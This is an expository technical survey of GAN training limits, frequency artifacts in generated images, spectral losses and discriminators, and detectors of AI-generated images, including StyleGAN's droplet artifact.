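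The result depends on the assumption that local pseudorandom generators exist. Nobody has proved this, but cryptographers widely believe it, and several broad families of algorithms provably fail to break Goldreich's candidate generator. Ordinary pseudorandom generators would not be enough, because they could be exponentially steep when written as neural networks, which would give the generator more power than the discriminators. Chen and colleagues also show that a proof without such an assumption would be hard to find, because proving that an explicit generator passes even shallow discriminators only slightly larger than its output would settle long-open questions about the limits of logic circuits.

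Four discriminators, with one to four hidden layers of 200 units each, were trained to distinguish the 200-bit outputs from random strings. None did better than guessing on new strings. This is only weak evidence that networks of this size can't detect the difference, because ordinary training might have missed a difference that they could represent.

### Discriminators matched to the generator

These results leave open whether a GAN whose generator has a more limited form can learn the right distribution. Bai, Ma and Risteski (2018), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, require the discriminators to be strong only against the generators in use. This condition, which they call restricted approximability, means that a small neural net distance guarantees a small Wasserstein distance for every distribution the generator can produce.

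If the generator is an invertible network, each output comes from exactly one input, and one can calculate an output's probability density by running the network backwards and correcting for how much it stretches space. The ideal discriminator's log-odds are $\log p-\log q$, where $p$ and $q$ are the densities of the data and the generator's outputs. If the data also come from such a network, a discriminator with at most two more layers than the generator can compute these log-odds. Bai and colleagues prove that in this case a neural net distance of $\varepsilon$ implies a Wasserstein distance of at most about $\sqrt\varepsilon$, and that the number of training samples needed grows only polynomially with the dimension.

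This does not contradict the earlier theorems, because a generator with a fixed list of images is not invertible. Bai and colleagues say they need to restrict the generator because arbitrary networks could probably produce pseudorandom outputs. However, invertible networks spread their outputs over the whole space, and Bai and colleagues suggest that real data do not come from such a network. They prove a weaker guarantee for networks that map a few input variables onto a thin surface, which is closer to how images behave.

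A more recent result concerns smooth distributions. Stéphanovitch, Aamari and Levrard (2023), in *Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators*, assume that the data lie on a smooth $d$-dimensional surface within a larger space. They construct generator and discriminator networks for which the expected Wasserstein error after $n$ training samples shrinks, apart from logarithmic factors, at the slower of the two rates

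$$n^{-(\beta+1)/(2\beta+d)}\quad\text{and}\quad n^{-1/2},$$

where $\beta$ measures the smoothness of the data. No other method can improve on this rate for every distribution of that kind. According to Stéphanovitch and colleagues, Puchkin and colleagues proved a similar result in 2024 for the original GAN and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but only for data that fill the whole space.

An optimal rate can still be very slow. With $\beta=1$, halving the error takes 64 times as many samples on a 10-dimensional surface and $2^{51}$ times as many on a 100-dimensional one. With $\beta=10$, the 100-dimensional surface still requires about 1,900 times as many. The constants in the bound also depend on the dimension. The theorem therefore does not guarantee efficient learning as the dimension grows, which is the case the pseudorandom construction concerns.

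### What gradient training finds

The guarantees for matched discriminators assume that training succeeds, and the negative theorems only prove that bad generators exist. Chen and colleagues consider it quite unlikely that ordinary GAN training would produce their generator, and suggest that training itself may avoid such generators. They also question whether a generator that passes every efficient test has failed, since people and later applications could not distinguish its output from real data either. That argument doesn't apply to a generator that produces only a short list of images, because its repetitions are easy to notice.

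In the DCGAN experiment with frozen generators, a discriminator trained from scratch quickly reached perfect accuracy. If the discriminator's size were the main limit on trained GANs, a new discriminator of the same size should have done little better than guess. Bai and colleagues cite similar observations and conjecture that poor optimization causes the lack of variety. But a discriminator can reach perfect accuracy by detecting small artifacts in each image, even if it cannot detect missing variety. Bai and colleagues' own experiments used curves in two dimensions, where the neural net distance closely followed the Wasserstein distance during training. This supports their conjecture only for very simple data.

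A few proofs cover gradient training itself. *SGD Learns One-Layer Networks in WGANs* (Lei, Lee and colleagues, 2019) shows that alternating gradient steps find the best solution in polynomial time and with a polynomial amount of data if the generator has one layer and can reproduce the target, and the discriminator is quadratic. *Forward Super-Resolution* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2021) proves efficient learning for certain distributions with a hierarchical structure, and presents experiments suggesting that real images have a similar structure. Neither result covers arbitrary image data.

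Gradient training can also end at a wrong distribution for reasons unrelated to cryptography. In the model that Becker and colleagues analysed, a generated point farther from any real data than the discriminator's width is influenced only by the discriminator's record of that point's past positions, and can move away in a straight line indefinitely. A wider discriminator makes this less likely, but it distinguishes nearby points less well, so training converges slowly once generated points are close to the data.

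## Frequency artifacts in generated images

Generated photographs that look flawless often still differ from real ones in their finest details. These differences are easiest to measure after splitting an image into waves of different frequencies. Researchers disagree about whether they come from how generators enlarge images or how discriminators shrink them. In principle, training against a discriminator that keeps learning from real and generated images should remove any consistent difference between the two.

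### The spectrum of an image

A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves of light and dark. Slow waves, or low frequencies, make up broad areas of shading, and fast waves make up edges, hair and grain. For a greyscale image of $N\times N$ pixels with brightness $I(m,n)$, the strength of the wave with $k$ cycles in one direction and $l$ in the other is the size of

$$F(k,l)=\sum_{m=0}^{N-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} I(m,n)\,e^{-2\pi i(km+ln)/N}.$$

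Its square, $|F(k,l)|^2$, is the power of that wave, and the powers of all the waves form the power spectrum. To simplify this, researchers average the power over all waves of the same frequency, whatever their direction. This gives a single curve, the radially averaged power spectrum $S(r)$, which runs from $r=0$ (constant brightness) to $r=1$ (the fastest alternation the pixels can represent).

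In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so high spatial frequencies have little power. *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (Frank, Eisenhofer et al., 2020) cites earlier studies in which power falls roughly with the square of the frequency, so a component with ten times the frequency has about 1% of the power.

One study compared real dog photographs with 10,000 generated ones from each of four GANs (BigGAN, ProGAN, StyleGAN and SN-DCGAN). Power fell towards high frequencies in both the real and the generated images, but the average spectra of the generated images often had a grid-like pattern that the real photographs lacked. StyleGAN's average spectrum was the closest to that of the real photographs.

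### How inserting zeros copies the spectrum

A generator turns a short list of random numbers into a large image by repeatedly doubling the resolution of its intermediate output. One common method, the transposed convolution, inserts zeros between the values and then applies a learned filter, which replaces each value with a weighted sum of its neighbours.

For example, a row of four values, 3, 2, 1, 2, repeats end to end. Inserting a zero after each value gives 3, 0, 2, 0, 1, 0, 2, 0. The table lists the strength of each wave by the number of cycles it completes across the row.

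| Signal | 0 cycles | 1 cycle | 2 cycles | 3 cycles | 4 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four values | 8 | 2 | 0 | – | – |
| With zeros inserted | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| With zeros, then the filter ½, 1, ½ | 16 | 3.41 | 0 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Ideal enlargement | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The inserted zeros contribute nothing to the sum in the Fourier transform, so the old spectrum simply repeats. If $\hat a_k$ is the transform of the original $N$ values, the transform of the longer signal is

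$$\hat a^{\text{up}}_k=\sum_{j=0}^{N-1}a_j\,e^{-2\pi i\,(2j)k/(2N)}=\hat a_{k \bmod N}.$$

The overall brightness, which has strength 8, therefore reappears at the highest frequency as an equally strong alternation from one value to the next. In an image, such alternation produces a regular grid called a checkerboard artifact.

The filter ½, 1, ½ fills each gap with the average of its two neighbours, which gives 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5. This is linear interpolation, or bilinear upsampling in two dimensions. It removes the fastest alternation, at four cycles, but leaves some of the copy at three cycles. It also weakens the genuine wave at one cycle by 15%. No symmetric filter of three values can do better on both copies, because the weights that cancel the wave at four cycles also determine how much of the wave at three cycles remains.

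### Tests of the upsampling explanation

In *Watch your Up-Convolution*, Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020) tested upsampling on its own. They shrank real images by a factor of two and trained a small network to restore them with a pixel-by-pixel loss. Transposed convolutions added large amounts of high-frequency noise, while interpolation left too little high-frequency detail. Even after they added a loss on the spectrum, neither one nor three layers of 3×3 filters could correct the distortion, but three layers of 5×5 filters greatly reduced it.

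Frank and colleagues retrained StyleGAN on bedroom photographs with three upsampling methods. Nearest-neighbour upsampling copies each pixel, bilinear upsampling also smooths the result, and binomial upsampling smooths it over a wider area. They then measured how accurately a linear classifier could separate real from generated images, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Upsampling in StyleGAN | Accuracy from frequencies | Accuracy from pixels |
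|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 98.2% | 74.8% |
| Bilinear | 86.0% | 62.1% |
| Binomial | 84.2% | 52.6% |

Smoother upsampling reduced the artifacts but did not eliminate them. A small convolutional network could still separate real from generated images perfectly for all three versions.

These tests show where the extra frequencies come from, but not why they survive training. A generator has learned filters after each upsampling step, and if the discriminator gave lower scores to images with checkerboard patterns, training would push those filters to remove the patterns. *Spectral Distribution Aware Image Generation* (Jung and Keuper, 2020) added the larger filters to a DCGAN but kept its ordinary discriminator. The FID on small face images improved from 17.7 to 15.3, yet a linear classifier could separate real and generated spectra more easily than before. The generator had more capacity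 to correct its spectrum, but the discriminator did not penalize spectral errors enough to make it do so.

### The case against the discriminator

A discriminator repeatedly halves an image's resolution to reduce it to a single score. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) argue in *SSD-GAN* that this loses high frequencies. For example, the fastest possible alternation is 1, −1, 1, −1. Keeping every second value gives 1, 1, which is indistinguishable from constant brightness. This is aliasing, in which a fast wave turns into a slower one because there are too few samples to represent it. Averaging neighbouring pairs instead gives 0, 0, which removes the alternation.

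To test whether StyleGAN's discriminator responds to high frequencies, Chen and colleagues changed their strength in 1,000 real photographs and measured the discriminator's scores. The average score hardly moved unless they altered a wide range of frequencies. They also trained a small GAN on a single 16×16 checkerboard image, and it failed to reproduce the pattern. When they gave the discriminator information about the spectrum, the same generator succeeded.

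This information can still survive downsampling because a discriminator usually applies learned filters and a nonlinear function first. If that function sets negative values to zero, the alternation 1, −1, 1, −1 becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, and averaging pairs gives 0.5, 0.5. A blank area would give 0, 0. The network can therefore turn a fast pattern into a steady signal before downsampling.

Chen and colleagues also tried wavelet-based downsampling, which keeps all the information in the image. The FID of a spectrally normalized GAN (SNGAN) on bedroom photographs worsened from 25.9 to 148, which suggests that lost information was not the main problem. They suspect that the extra detail contained too much noise for the discriminator to learn meaningful content.

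*Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2021) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that discriminators rely too much on high frequencies. The researchers replaced the high frequencies of real images with those of other images, then scored the results with the discriminator of an SNGAN trained on CIFAR-10's small photographs. The average score was lower when the replacements came from generated images than from real ones. In some examples, an image reduced to only its high frequencies scored the same as the original, while a slightly blurred version scored differently.

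The experiments used different networks and very different image sizes, so both results can be correct. StyleGAN's discriminator blurs its features before each downsampling step, while SNGAN's does not. The two tests also changed the images in different ways, and the high-frequency content of an image can be strong or barely present.

### Testing the two networks separately

High frequencies are almost always weak in ordinary photographs, so when a network misses them, the cause could be either their frequency or their weakness. Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021) separated these effects in *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models* by creating test images with two equally strong groups of waves, one at about a tenth of the maximum frequency and the other at about eight tenths.

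To test the generator, researchers removed the discriminator, paired ten images with ten random inputs, and trained the generator to reproduce each image pixel by pixel. The table gives the accuracy in decibels, where an increase of 10 means one-tenth the squared error.

| Upsampling in the generator | Images with strong high frequencies | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 21.1 | 34.9 |
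| Nearest-neighbour | 30.7 | 40.9 |
| Zero insertion | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Rearranging channels into pixels | 38.6 | 42.3 |

With bilinear upsampling, the generator had trouble with the high-frequency group throughout training. With nearest-neighbour upsampling, it learned that group late. With the other two methods, it learned both groups at about the same speed but produced checkerboard artifacts at the highest frequency.

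Schwarz and colleagues then added a loss that compares the logarithms of the two spectra:

$$L_S=\frac1K\sum_k\Big(\log S_{\text{generated}}(k)-\log S_{\text{real}}(k)\Big)^2,$$

where $K$ is the number of frequencies. The checkerboards from zero insertion and channel rearrangement largely disappeared. The generator's filters could therefore compensate for them, but the pixel loss had given them little reason to. The extra loss helped bilinear upsampling less, perhaps because missing high frequencies are harder to restore than surplus ones are to remove.

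The pixel loss does little to correct errors in faint waves because the total squared error over the pixels equals, apart from a constant factor, the total squared error over the waves that make up the image. Suppose a slow wave that should have strength 100 is off by 1%, and a fast wave that should have strength 0.1 has twice that strength. The squared errors are 1 and 0.01, so the slow wave adds a hundred times as much to the loss. If the loss instead compared strengths on a logarithmic scale, the fast wave's squared error would be thousands of times larger than the slow wave's.

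To test the discriminator, Schwarz and colleagues removed the generator. They paired each of ten sets of pixels with a real image and changed the pixels directly to raise the discriminator's score while the discriminator continued to train. Any remaining errors would then come from the discriminator's guidance, not from a generator's upsampling.

Both groups of waves appeared in the pixels at about the same pace, whichever downsampling method the discriminator used. High frequencies were no harder to correct than low ones when the two were equally strong. The errors remained at the frequencies between the two groups, where the real images had little power. Faces have little power at high frequencies, so on celebrity faces this looked like a failure at high frequencies.

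The SSD-GAN paper was right that downsampling can harm the training signal, even though the discriminator can detect high frequencies. A discriminator without downsampling reconstructed the faces with an accuracy of 28.1 decibels, compared with 24.2 to 25.5 for the three that used it, all of which left visible artifacts.

### What kind of blind spot this is

According to these experiments, discriminators miss weak components of an image at any frequency. They miss high frequencies in most photographs because those components are weak there. A generator of images with strong fine patterns, such as woven cloth, might get good guidance at high frequencies and poor guidance at others.

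A linear classifier can detect frequency artifacts when given an image's spectrum, so a discriminator's failure to detect them differs from the blind spots caused by its limited size. An ordinary discriminator receives the same information in the form of pixels, but a weak wave changes those pixels very little and so has little effect on the score.

The limits on the discriminator's slope that stop training from circling may also make faint errors harder to correct. If the score can change by at most $L$ times the change in the image, removing a faint pattern of size $\delta$ can change the score by at most $L\delta$. Schwarz and colleagues trained their discriminators with the $R_1$ penalty, which discourages steep slopes at real images.

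These discriminators were retrained throughout, including in the experiment that optimized pixels directly. Retraining kept correcting errors in the strong waves but not in the weak ones.

### Losses and discriminators that use the spectrum

Durall and colleagues added a penalty to the generator's loss. If $R_i$ is the average real power at frequency $i$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $g_i$ is the power in a generated image, the penalty is the average over all frequencies of

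$$-R_i\log g_i-(1-R_i)\log(1-g_i).$$

Together with three layers of 5×5 filters, this brought the average spectra of four GANs close to those of real celebrity faces. However, the penalty is smallest when $g_i=R_i$ for every image, so it pushes all images towards the same average spectrum. Jung and Keuper found that the spectra of real faces vary considerably, particularly at the highest frequencies, where they form two distinct groups.

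Later tests of this penalty had mixed results. In Jung and Keuper's experiments on small face images, it worsened a DCGAN's FID from 15.3 to 29.9, and two of five training runs collapsed. Chen and colleagues found that it improved SNGAN's FID on bedroom images from 25.9 to 17.0. Frank and colleagues tried their own spectral penalty and spectral discriminator, but these had no effect at low weights, and training collapsed at high weights.

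Jung and Keuper replaced the fixed penalty with a second discriminator that receives only the radially averaged spectrum. It has a single layer, with 726 parameters for a 1024×1024 image, and trains alongside the ordinary discriminator. The generator can then learn the whole range of real spectra instead of their average. The table shows a linear classifier's accuracy at separating real from generated spectra, converted from the score that Jung and Keuper report.

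| Generator and image width | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | FID without | FID with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, 64 pixels | 92% | 58% | 15.3 | 15.6 |
| DCGAN, 128 pixels | 100% | 64% | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| DCGAN, 256 pixels | 100% | 75% | 20.1 | 20.9 |
| StyleGAN2, 1,024 pixels | 96% | 88% | 2.7 | 3.3 |

The second discriminator worked well on small images and much less well on large ones. It barely changed FID on the DCGANs, although it removed most of the spectral difference at 64 pixels, so FID is evidently a poor measure of this kind of error. Chen and colleagues point out that the network used to compute FID also downsamples its input and may lose high frequencies.

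Schwarz and colleagues repeated the test on StyleGAN2 with a somewhat different spectral classifier. On dog photographs, the second discriminator lowered the classifier's accuracy from 92% to 66% but worsened FID from 7.4 to 12.1. Training had corrected the spectrum mainly by changing the backgrounds, which made the images look worse. On faces, accuracy fell only from 99% to 94%, and the excess at the highest frequencies remained.

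Jung and Keuper's plots suggested that the spectra of StyleGAN2's faces matched those of real faces almost perfectly, whereas Schwarz and colleagues found an excess of high frequencies. Schwarz and colleagues traced the disagreement to the order of two operations. Jung and Keuper took the logarithm of each image's spectrum and then averaged, while Schwarz and colleagues averaged first. The excess showed clearly only with the second method, which gives more weight to images with unusually strong high frequencies.

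The radially averaged spectrum also discards most of the image. Very different pictures can have the same averaged spectrum, so a generator can match it without looking more realistic. In the experiment with adjustable pixels, adding this second discriminator improved the spectra but made the reconstructed images look worse. Schwarz and colleagues then gave a fully connected discriminator the complete two-dimensional spectrum of 64×64 faces. Accuracy rose from 26–32 decibels, depending on the downsampling method, to 46–54 decibels. Such a network would be far too large for ordinary images, and a convolutional version that could handle them lost the benefit.

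SSD-GAN uses the spectrum in a less direct way. A small classifier $C$ scores each image's radially averaged spectrum $\phi(x)$, and the method combines this with the ordinary discriminator's score:

$$D^{ss}(x)=\lambda D(x)+(1-\lambda)\,C(\phi(x)),$$

with $\lambda=0.5$. The generator receives no gradient through $C$. Chen and colleagues found that this gradient harmed training, so $C$ only increases the weight of generated images with unrealistic spectra. StyleGAN's FID on faces improved from 4.40 to 4.06, and SNGAN's FID on bedrooms fell from 25.9 to 15.2, or to 10.6 with Durall's penalty as well. When Schwarz and colleagues compared a version of this reweighting with the spectral discriminator, the reweighting corrected the spectra much less. A better FID therefore did not require a realistic spectrum.

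### Removing high frequencies before the discriminator

Li and colleagues filtered high frequencies out of both real and generated images before the discriminator received them, so that it would have to judge them by shapes and shading. The generator therefore gets no gradient for the removed frequencies.

On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues improved FID from 20.1 to 18.7 by applying a moderate filter to real images, to generated images and during the generator's updates. When they filtered only the generated images in the discriminator's training, FID rose to 100. The discriminator could then identify fake images by their missing frequencies, while the generator's updates still used unfiltered images.

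The full method improved FID on celebrity faces from 12.5 to 7.2 with SNGAN, and from 21.5 to 6.6 with another GAN. Li and colleagues report that, on a dataset of varied small photographs, the high frequencies in generated images did not get worse even though the discriminator no longer evaluated them. The filter stopped errors in fine detail from dominating training, but it did not solve the spectral problem.

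Filtering also improved SSD-GAN, even though the two methods are based on opposite diagnoses. On CIFAR-10, adding the filter lowered SSD-GAN's FID from 16.7 to 15.4. The filter may let the ordinary discriminator respond mainly to larger structures, while the small classifier still evaluates the spectrum.

### The alias-free layers of StyleGAN3

StyleGAN3, which NVIDIA researchers introduced in 2021, addresses aliasing inside the generator. In videos made with StyleGAN2, hair and skin texture tended to stay at the same pixel positions while the face moved beneath them. Aliasing gives a generator information about each pixel's position on the grid, which it can use to attach details to that position.

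Careful upsampling alone does not prevent this, because nonlinear functions also create high frequencies. For example, cutting off the negative half of a smooth wave leaves sharp corners, which contain frequencies that may be too high for the grid. StyleGAN3 increases the resolution before each nonlinear function, applies the function, filters out the frequencies that the original grid cannot hold, and returns to the original resolution. Details then move with the objects they belong to, and the FID remains close to StyleGAN2's.

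Alias-free layers reduce the artifacts that a generator creates by accident, but they do not make the discriminator more sensitive to weak frequency components, as spectral discriminators are meant to. If Schwarz and colleagues are right about the discriminator, alias-free layers alone should not make the whole spectrum realistic.

### Spectra of more recent generators

Most of these experiments used GANs from 2015 to 2020. Studies from 2025 and 2026 still find spectral differences, including in diffusion models. *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) compares radially averaged spectra and finds that power in real photographs falls all the way to the highest frequency. In generated images it falls and then turns upwards near the end. The paper measures the upturn as

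$$\Delta=\log_{10}S(1)-\min_{r\ge r_0}\log_{10}S(r),$$

where $r_0$ marks the start of the high-frequency tail. A value of 0.5 would mean that the power at the end is about three times the minimum.

The upturn appears in images from GANs, diffusion models and autoregressive models, and in images reconstructed by variational autoencoders, which compress an image and then decode it. Many diffusion models generate a compressed image and use an autoencoder's decoder to turn it into pixels, so some of their upturn probably comes from the decoder.

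This makes it unlikely that the GAN training game is the only cause. Discriminators may still contribute, since developers often train these decoders with an adversarial loss too. Many of these systems also share upsampling and losses that give little weight to faint detail.

Images from diffusion models also differ from real ones in a way that depends on the number of denoising steps. *Enhancing Frequency Forgery Clues for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2025) finds that the difference grows with frequency and that the generated images usually have less fine detail. More denoising steps bring the spectrum closer to that of real images, and the middle and high frequencies form mainly in the last steps. This suggests that a model that takes only a few steps would have more trouble with fine detail, which is also where the adversarially trained one-step generators improved most.

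Studies differ on whether diffusion images have too much or too little high-frequency power. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) cites measurements by Corvi and colleagues in which diffusion models often shift power towards high frequencies. The result may depend on the model, the number of steps and the exact range of frequencies, since an image can have too little power over most of the high-frequency range and still show a rise in power at the highest frequencies.

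*Frequency Bias Matters* (2025) finds that ProGAN and StyleGAN each produce a characteristic spectral pattern on celebrity faces, and that their images generally differ more from real ones at higher frequencies. This confirms the earlier findings, but the two generators date from 2017 and 2018, so the result does not show how newer GANs such as R3GAN compare.

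## Flaws that a second classifier finds

Spectral differences are one kind of flaw that can survive GAN training. Researchers can also test for flaws without knowing in advance what to look for. They freeze a generator and train a new classifier to separate its images from real ones, as Arjovsky and Bottou did with a DCGAN. The classifier is then tested on images it has not seen, so that it cannot succeed by memorizing. If it still succeeds, the generator's images differ consistently from real ones in a way that training against the discriminator did not correct.

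The test does not show why the difference remained. The discriminator may have failed to detect it, lost the ability to detect it during training, or lowered the scores of flawed images without giving the generator a useful gradient. The new classifier also has an easier task, because the generator no longer changes. The difference may not come from the generator at all. If only the real images had gone through JPEG compression, for example, a classifier could succeed by detecting the compression.

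### Training new GANs against the classifiers

In *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"*, Pathak and Dufour (2023) trained GANs in rounds to test whether they improve when they must fool such classifiers as well as their own discriminators.

1. Train a group of GANs from different random starting weights.
2. Freeze the generators and train new classifiers to separate their images from real ones.
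3. Freeze the classifiers and train a new group of GANs from scratch, with the classifiers' scores added to the generator's loss.
4. Train new classifiers on the new generators' images, and repeat.

In round $i$, counting from 0, each generator minimizes the average of

$$-\log D(G(z))-\varphi\sum_{j=0}^{i-1}\log C_j(G(z)),$$

where $D$ is its own discriminator, $C_j$ is a frozen classifier from round $j$, and $\varphi$ sets the classifiers' weight. The generator therefore trains against one retrained judge and a growing number of frozen ones.

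The main experiments used StyleGAN2 on 256×256 photographs of faces, with three standard image classifiers. ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 have more than 20 million parameters each, and MobileNetV2 has 2.3 million. All three started from random weights. Both real and generated faces went through JPEG compression first. A smaller experiment used a DCGAN and a simple convolutional classifier on handwritten digits.

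In round 0, classifiers also worked on generators they had not trained on. Images from a single generator were enough for good results with the DCGAN, but a classifier for StyleGAN2 needed images from several generators, and Pathak and Dufour used 15. These generators had the same architecture and training data but different starting weights. Pathak and Dufour call a flaw that appears reliably across a generator's images a "knowledge gap", and they describe these gaps as correlated because independently trained generators share them.

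They then ran five rounds with StyleGAN2 and ResNet-50. The table gives the share of generated images that each round's classifiers classified as fake. The classifiers also correctly classified at least 95% of held-out real images.

| Classifiers | Generators, round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 0 | 99.3% | 2.8% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| Round 1 | 0.0% | 99.6% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
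| Round 2 | 0.1% | 73.4% | 95.7% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Round 3 | 0.4% | 86.8% | 18.4% | 93.1% | 1.8% |
| Round 4 | 0.7% | 71.3% | 51.0% | 6.8% | 85.8% |
| FID of the generators | 37.0 | 36.6 | 36.7 | 36.4 | 36.8 |

The new generators learned to pass the old classifiers early in training, even with $\varphi$ at only 0.001. But their images did not get better or worse, judging by FID and the researchers' own inspection. (These FIDs are far above the one Huang and colleagues list for StyleGAN2, so they are useful only for comparing the rounds.) In every round, new classifiers could again recognize most of the images, including those from generators they had not trained on, so the generators had replaced one set of shared flaws with another.

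Classifiers from rounds 1 to 4 accepted almost every image from the original generators. Each classifier was trained from scratch on only its own round's images, so forgetting does not explain this result. A judge trained only on the newest outputs can therefore accept almost all older ones. The result also suggests that the round 1 flaws were not already present in the original images behind more obvious ones, because the round 1 classifiers would then have recognized some of those images. The experiment does not identify the flaws, but the generators may have added something new or overcorrected a property that was wrong before.

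Pathak and Dufour also tried a loss that included only the previous round's classifier. The generators' images then fooled that classifier, but the one from two rounds earlier recognized them easily, so the flaws alternated between two sets. This resembles the cycling in the A, B and C example, although Pathak and Dufour trained new networks in each round.

The detection rate on the newest generators fell from 99% to 86% over the five rounds, which are too few to establish a trend. Pathak and Dufour think the independent generators may gradually stop sharing flaws, which would make detection harder without necessarily making the images more realistic.

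With a large enough $\varphi$, the DCGAN, by contrast, produced outputs that passed the frozen classifier in its loss but still had flaws that other classifiers of the same design could detect. At large values of $\varphi$, its digits collapsed into nearly identical strokes.

### Classifiers with different architectures

A StyleGAN2 generator that fooled one ResNet-50 also fooled nearly all the others, but it was much less successful against other architectures. The next table shows the share of fakes recognized by classifiers that were not used to train the generator.

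| Held-out classifier | Generator trained against ResNet-50 | Against Inception-v3 | Against MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 74% | 50% |
| Inception-v3 | 51% | 16% | 53% |
| MobileNetV2 | 31% | 36% | 41% |

The averages for MobileNetV2 combine very different results from individual classifiers. Pathak and Dufour trained ten generators, each against a different MobileNetV2, and tested each one on all ten classifiers. The eighth classifier recognized only 2% of the images from the generator trained against the seventh as generated, but each of the first six recognized at least 98%. Pathak and Dufour suggest that such a small network learns only some of the available flaws, and that different copies learn different ones. When they added more MobileNetV2 classifiers to the loss, the generator began to pass others that were not in the loss.

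So retraining a judge from new starting weights may not be enough to find the flaws that the previous judge missed, but changing its architecture may help. However, the experiment covers only one GAN design on one set of photographs.

### How far detectors transfer to other generators

In an earlier study, *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested whether a classifier trained on one kind of generator could detect images from others. They trained a ResNet-50 on real photographs and on images from a single design, ProGAN, with a separate model for each of 20 categories such as cars or churches, then tested it on ten other image-making methods. They measured average precision, which is 100% if the classifier ranks every fake as more fake than every real image, and about 50% for guessing.

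| Images from | Average precision |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN | 99.6% |
| BigGAN | 84.5% |
| CycleGAN | 93.5% |
| Cascaded Refinement Networks (no discriminator) | 98.2% |
| A super-resolution network | 70.5% |

The same classifier reached 99.1% average precision on StyleGAN2, which appeared after the paper was written. Training on varied images helped, as did blurring and compressing some of them at random. Without the blurring and compression, average precision on BigGAN was only 72.2%.

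Two of the ten methods used no adversarial training, and the classifier still reached about 98% on both, so the shared flaws cannot all come from discriminators. For most generators, the images that the classifier rated more fake did not look noticeably worse. Wang and colleagues concluded that the classifier probably relied on low-level traces left by convolutional networks. The upsampling patterns in the spectrum are a likely example.

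Average precision also makes the classifier look more useful than it may be in practice, because it measures only how well the classifier ranks generated images above real ones. In a later test, *AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) reports that this detector had an average precision of 91.4% on images from AttGAN, a face-editing GAN, but an accuracy of only 65.8%. Accuracy was low despite the good ranking because the usual threshold was wrong for these images.

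The "for now" in the title was justified. *REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on images from 42 recent text-to-image models. It left out older GANs, partly because detectors in early trials recognized images from two of them almost perfectly. On the hardest set, which contained high-quality images after compression, blurring and similar processing, the best existing conventional detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.550. ROC-AUC is the probability that a random fake gets a higher "fake" score than a random real image, so guessing gives 0.5. The best detector trained on the new dataset reached 0.752.

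That comparison combines new generators with heavy image processing. On the same difficult images before processing, the score of a detector called DIRE rose from 0.479 to 0.869 after training on the dataset. Recent generators therefore still leave detectable differences, but older detectors often miss them. Gushchin and colleagues also found that processing mainly made detectors mistake real images for fakes.

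A detector can fail to transfer even between two current generators. In *SciFigDetect* (2026), a detector trained on scientific figures from Google's Nano Banana recognized 97.6% of such figures but only 28.4% of those from a GPT image model. Training on both sources improved most of the detectors tested. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports that an existing detector, B-Free, scored 98.9 out of 100 on Stable Diffusion 1.3 but 72.1 on GPT-Image-2. Retraining B-Free on a newer dataset without GPT-Image-2 images raised the second score only to 76.4.

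Some detection methods transfer better. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) builds a detector by searching one diffusion model for images that expose a detector's weaknesses. It reports an average of 93.8% on GANs and an autoregressive model, which it did not use in the search, so different families of generator still share some flaws. But a low detection rate from an old classifier is weak evidence that a new generator is more realistic, since the new generator's flaws may just be different.

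### The droplets in StyleGAN's images

Most images from the original StyleGAN contain a blob that looks like a drop of water. Unlike the flaws in Pathak and Dufour's experiment, the blob is often visible, and researchers found its probable cause. In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019), Karras, Laine and colleagues called the blob's persistence puzzling because the discriminator should have been able to detect it.

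They traced the droplets to a normalization step in StyleGAN's generator. The generator represents an image as many feature maps, which are grids of numbers that each represent some visual property. For every image, the normalization step rescaled each map to a fixed mean and variance. This erased information about the maps' relative strengths, which later layers might need.

A large spike at one position can get around this. Suppose a 64×64 map has 4,096 values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and one of them changes to 64. The variance roughly doubles, so normalization shrinks all the other values to about 71% of their former size. A spike of 192 shrinks them to about 32%. The generator's weights can thus control the strength of the whole map by setting the size of one spike, which appears in the picture as a droplet.

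Two findings support this explanation. The droplets disappeared completely when Karras and colleagues removed the normalization. The rare images without a droplet, perhaps one in a thousand, were badly corrupted, because the generator had come to depend on the spike and without it the features became too strong in later layers.

StyleGAN2 replaced the normalization with a correction to the weights, based on the expected strength of the feature maps rather than their actual values in each image. This removed the droplets and kept control over the image's style. FID only fell from 4.40 to 4.39, so it had barely reflected a flaw that people could see.

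The cause may not be specific to StyleGAN. *Separating Content and Style for Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (2021) reports similar droplets in another generator with this kind of normalization, and fixes them differently, by limiting the scaling values applied after the normalization. *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN* (2021) likewise attributes the artifacts to the architecture, which lets some internal values grow much larger than others.

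Karras and colleagues hypothesize that the generator is "intentionally sneaking" information about signal strength past the normalization. Their experiments support the mechanism but provide no evidence of intention. Gradient descent would strengthen a spike if doing so raised the discriminator's score, without any plan to get around the normalization.

It is also unclear whether the droplets were a blind spot. The discriminator may have given images with droplets lower scores, but small steps towards removing the droplets may have damaged the rest of the image and lowered the score further. Neither finding shows how the discriminator scored the droplets.

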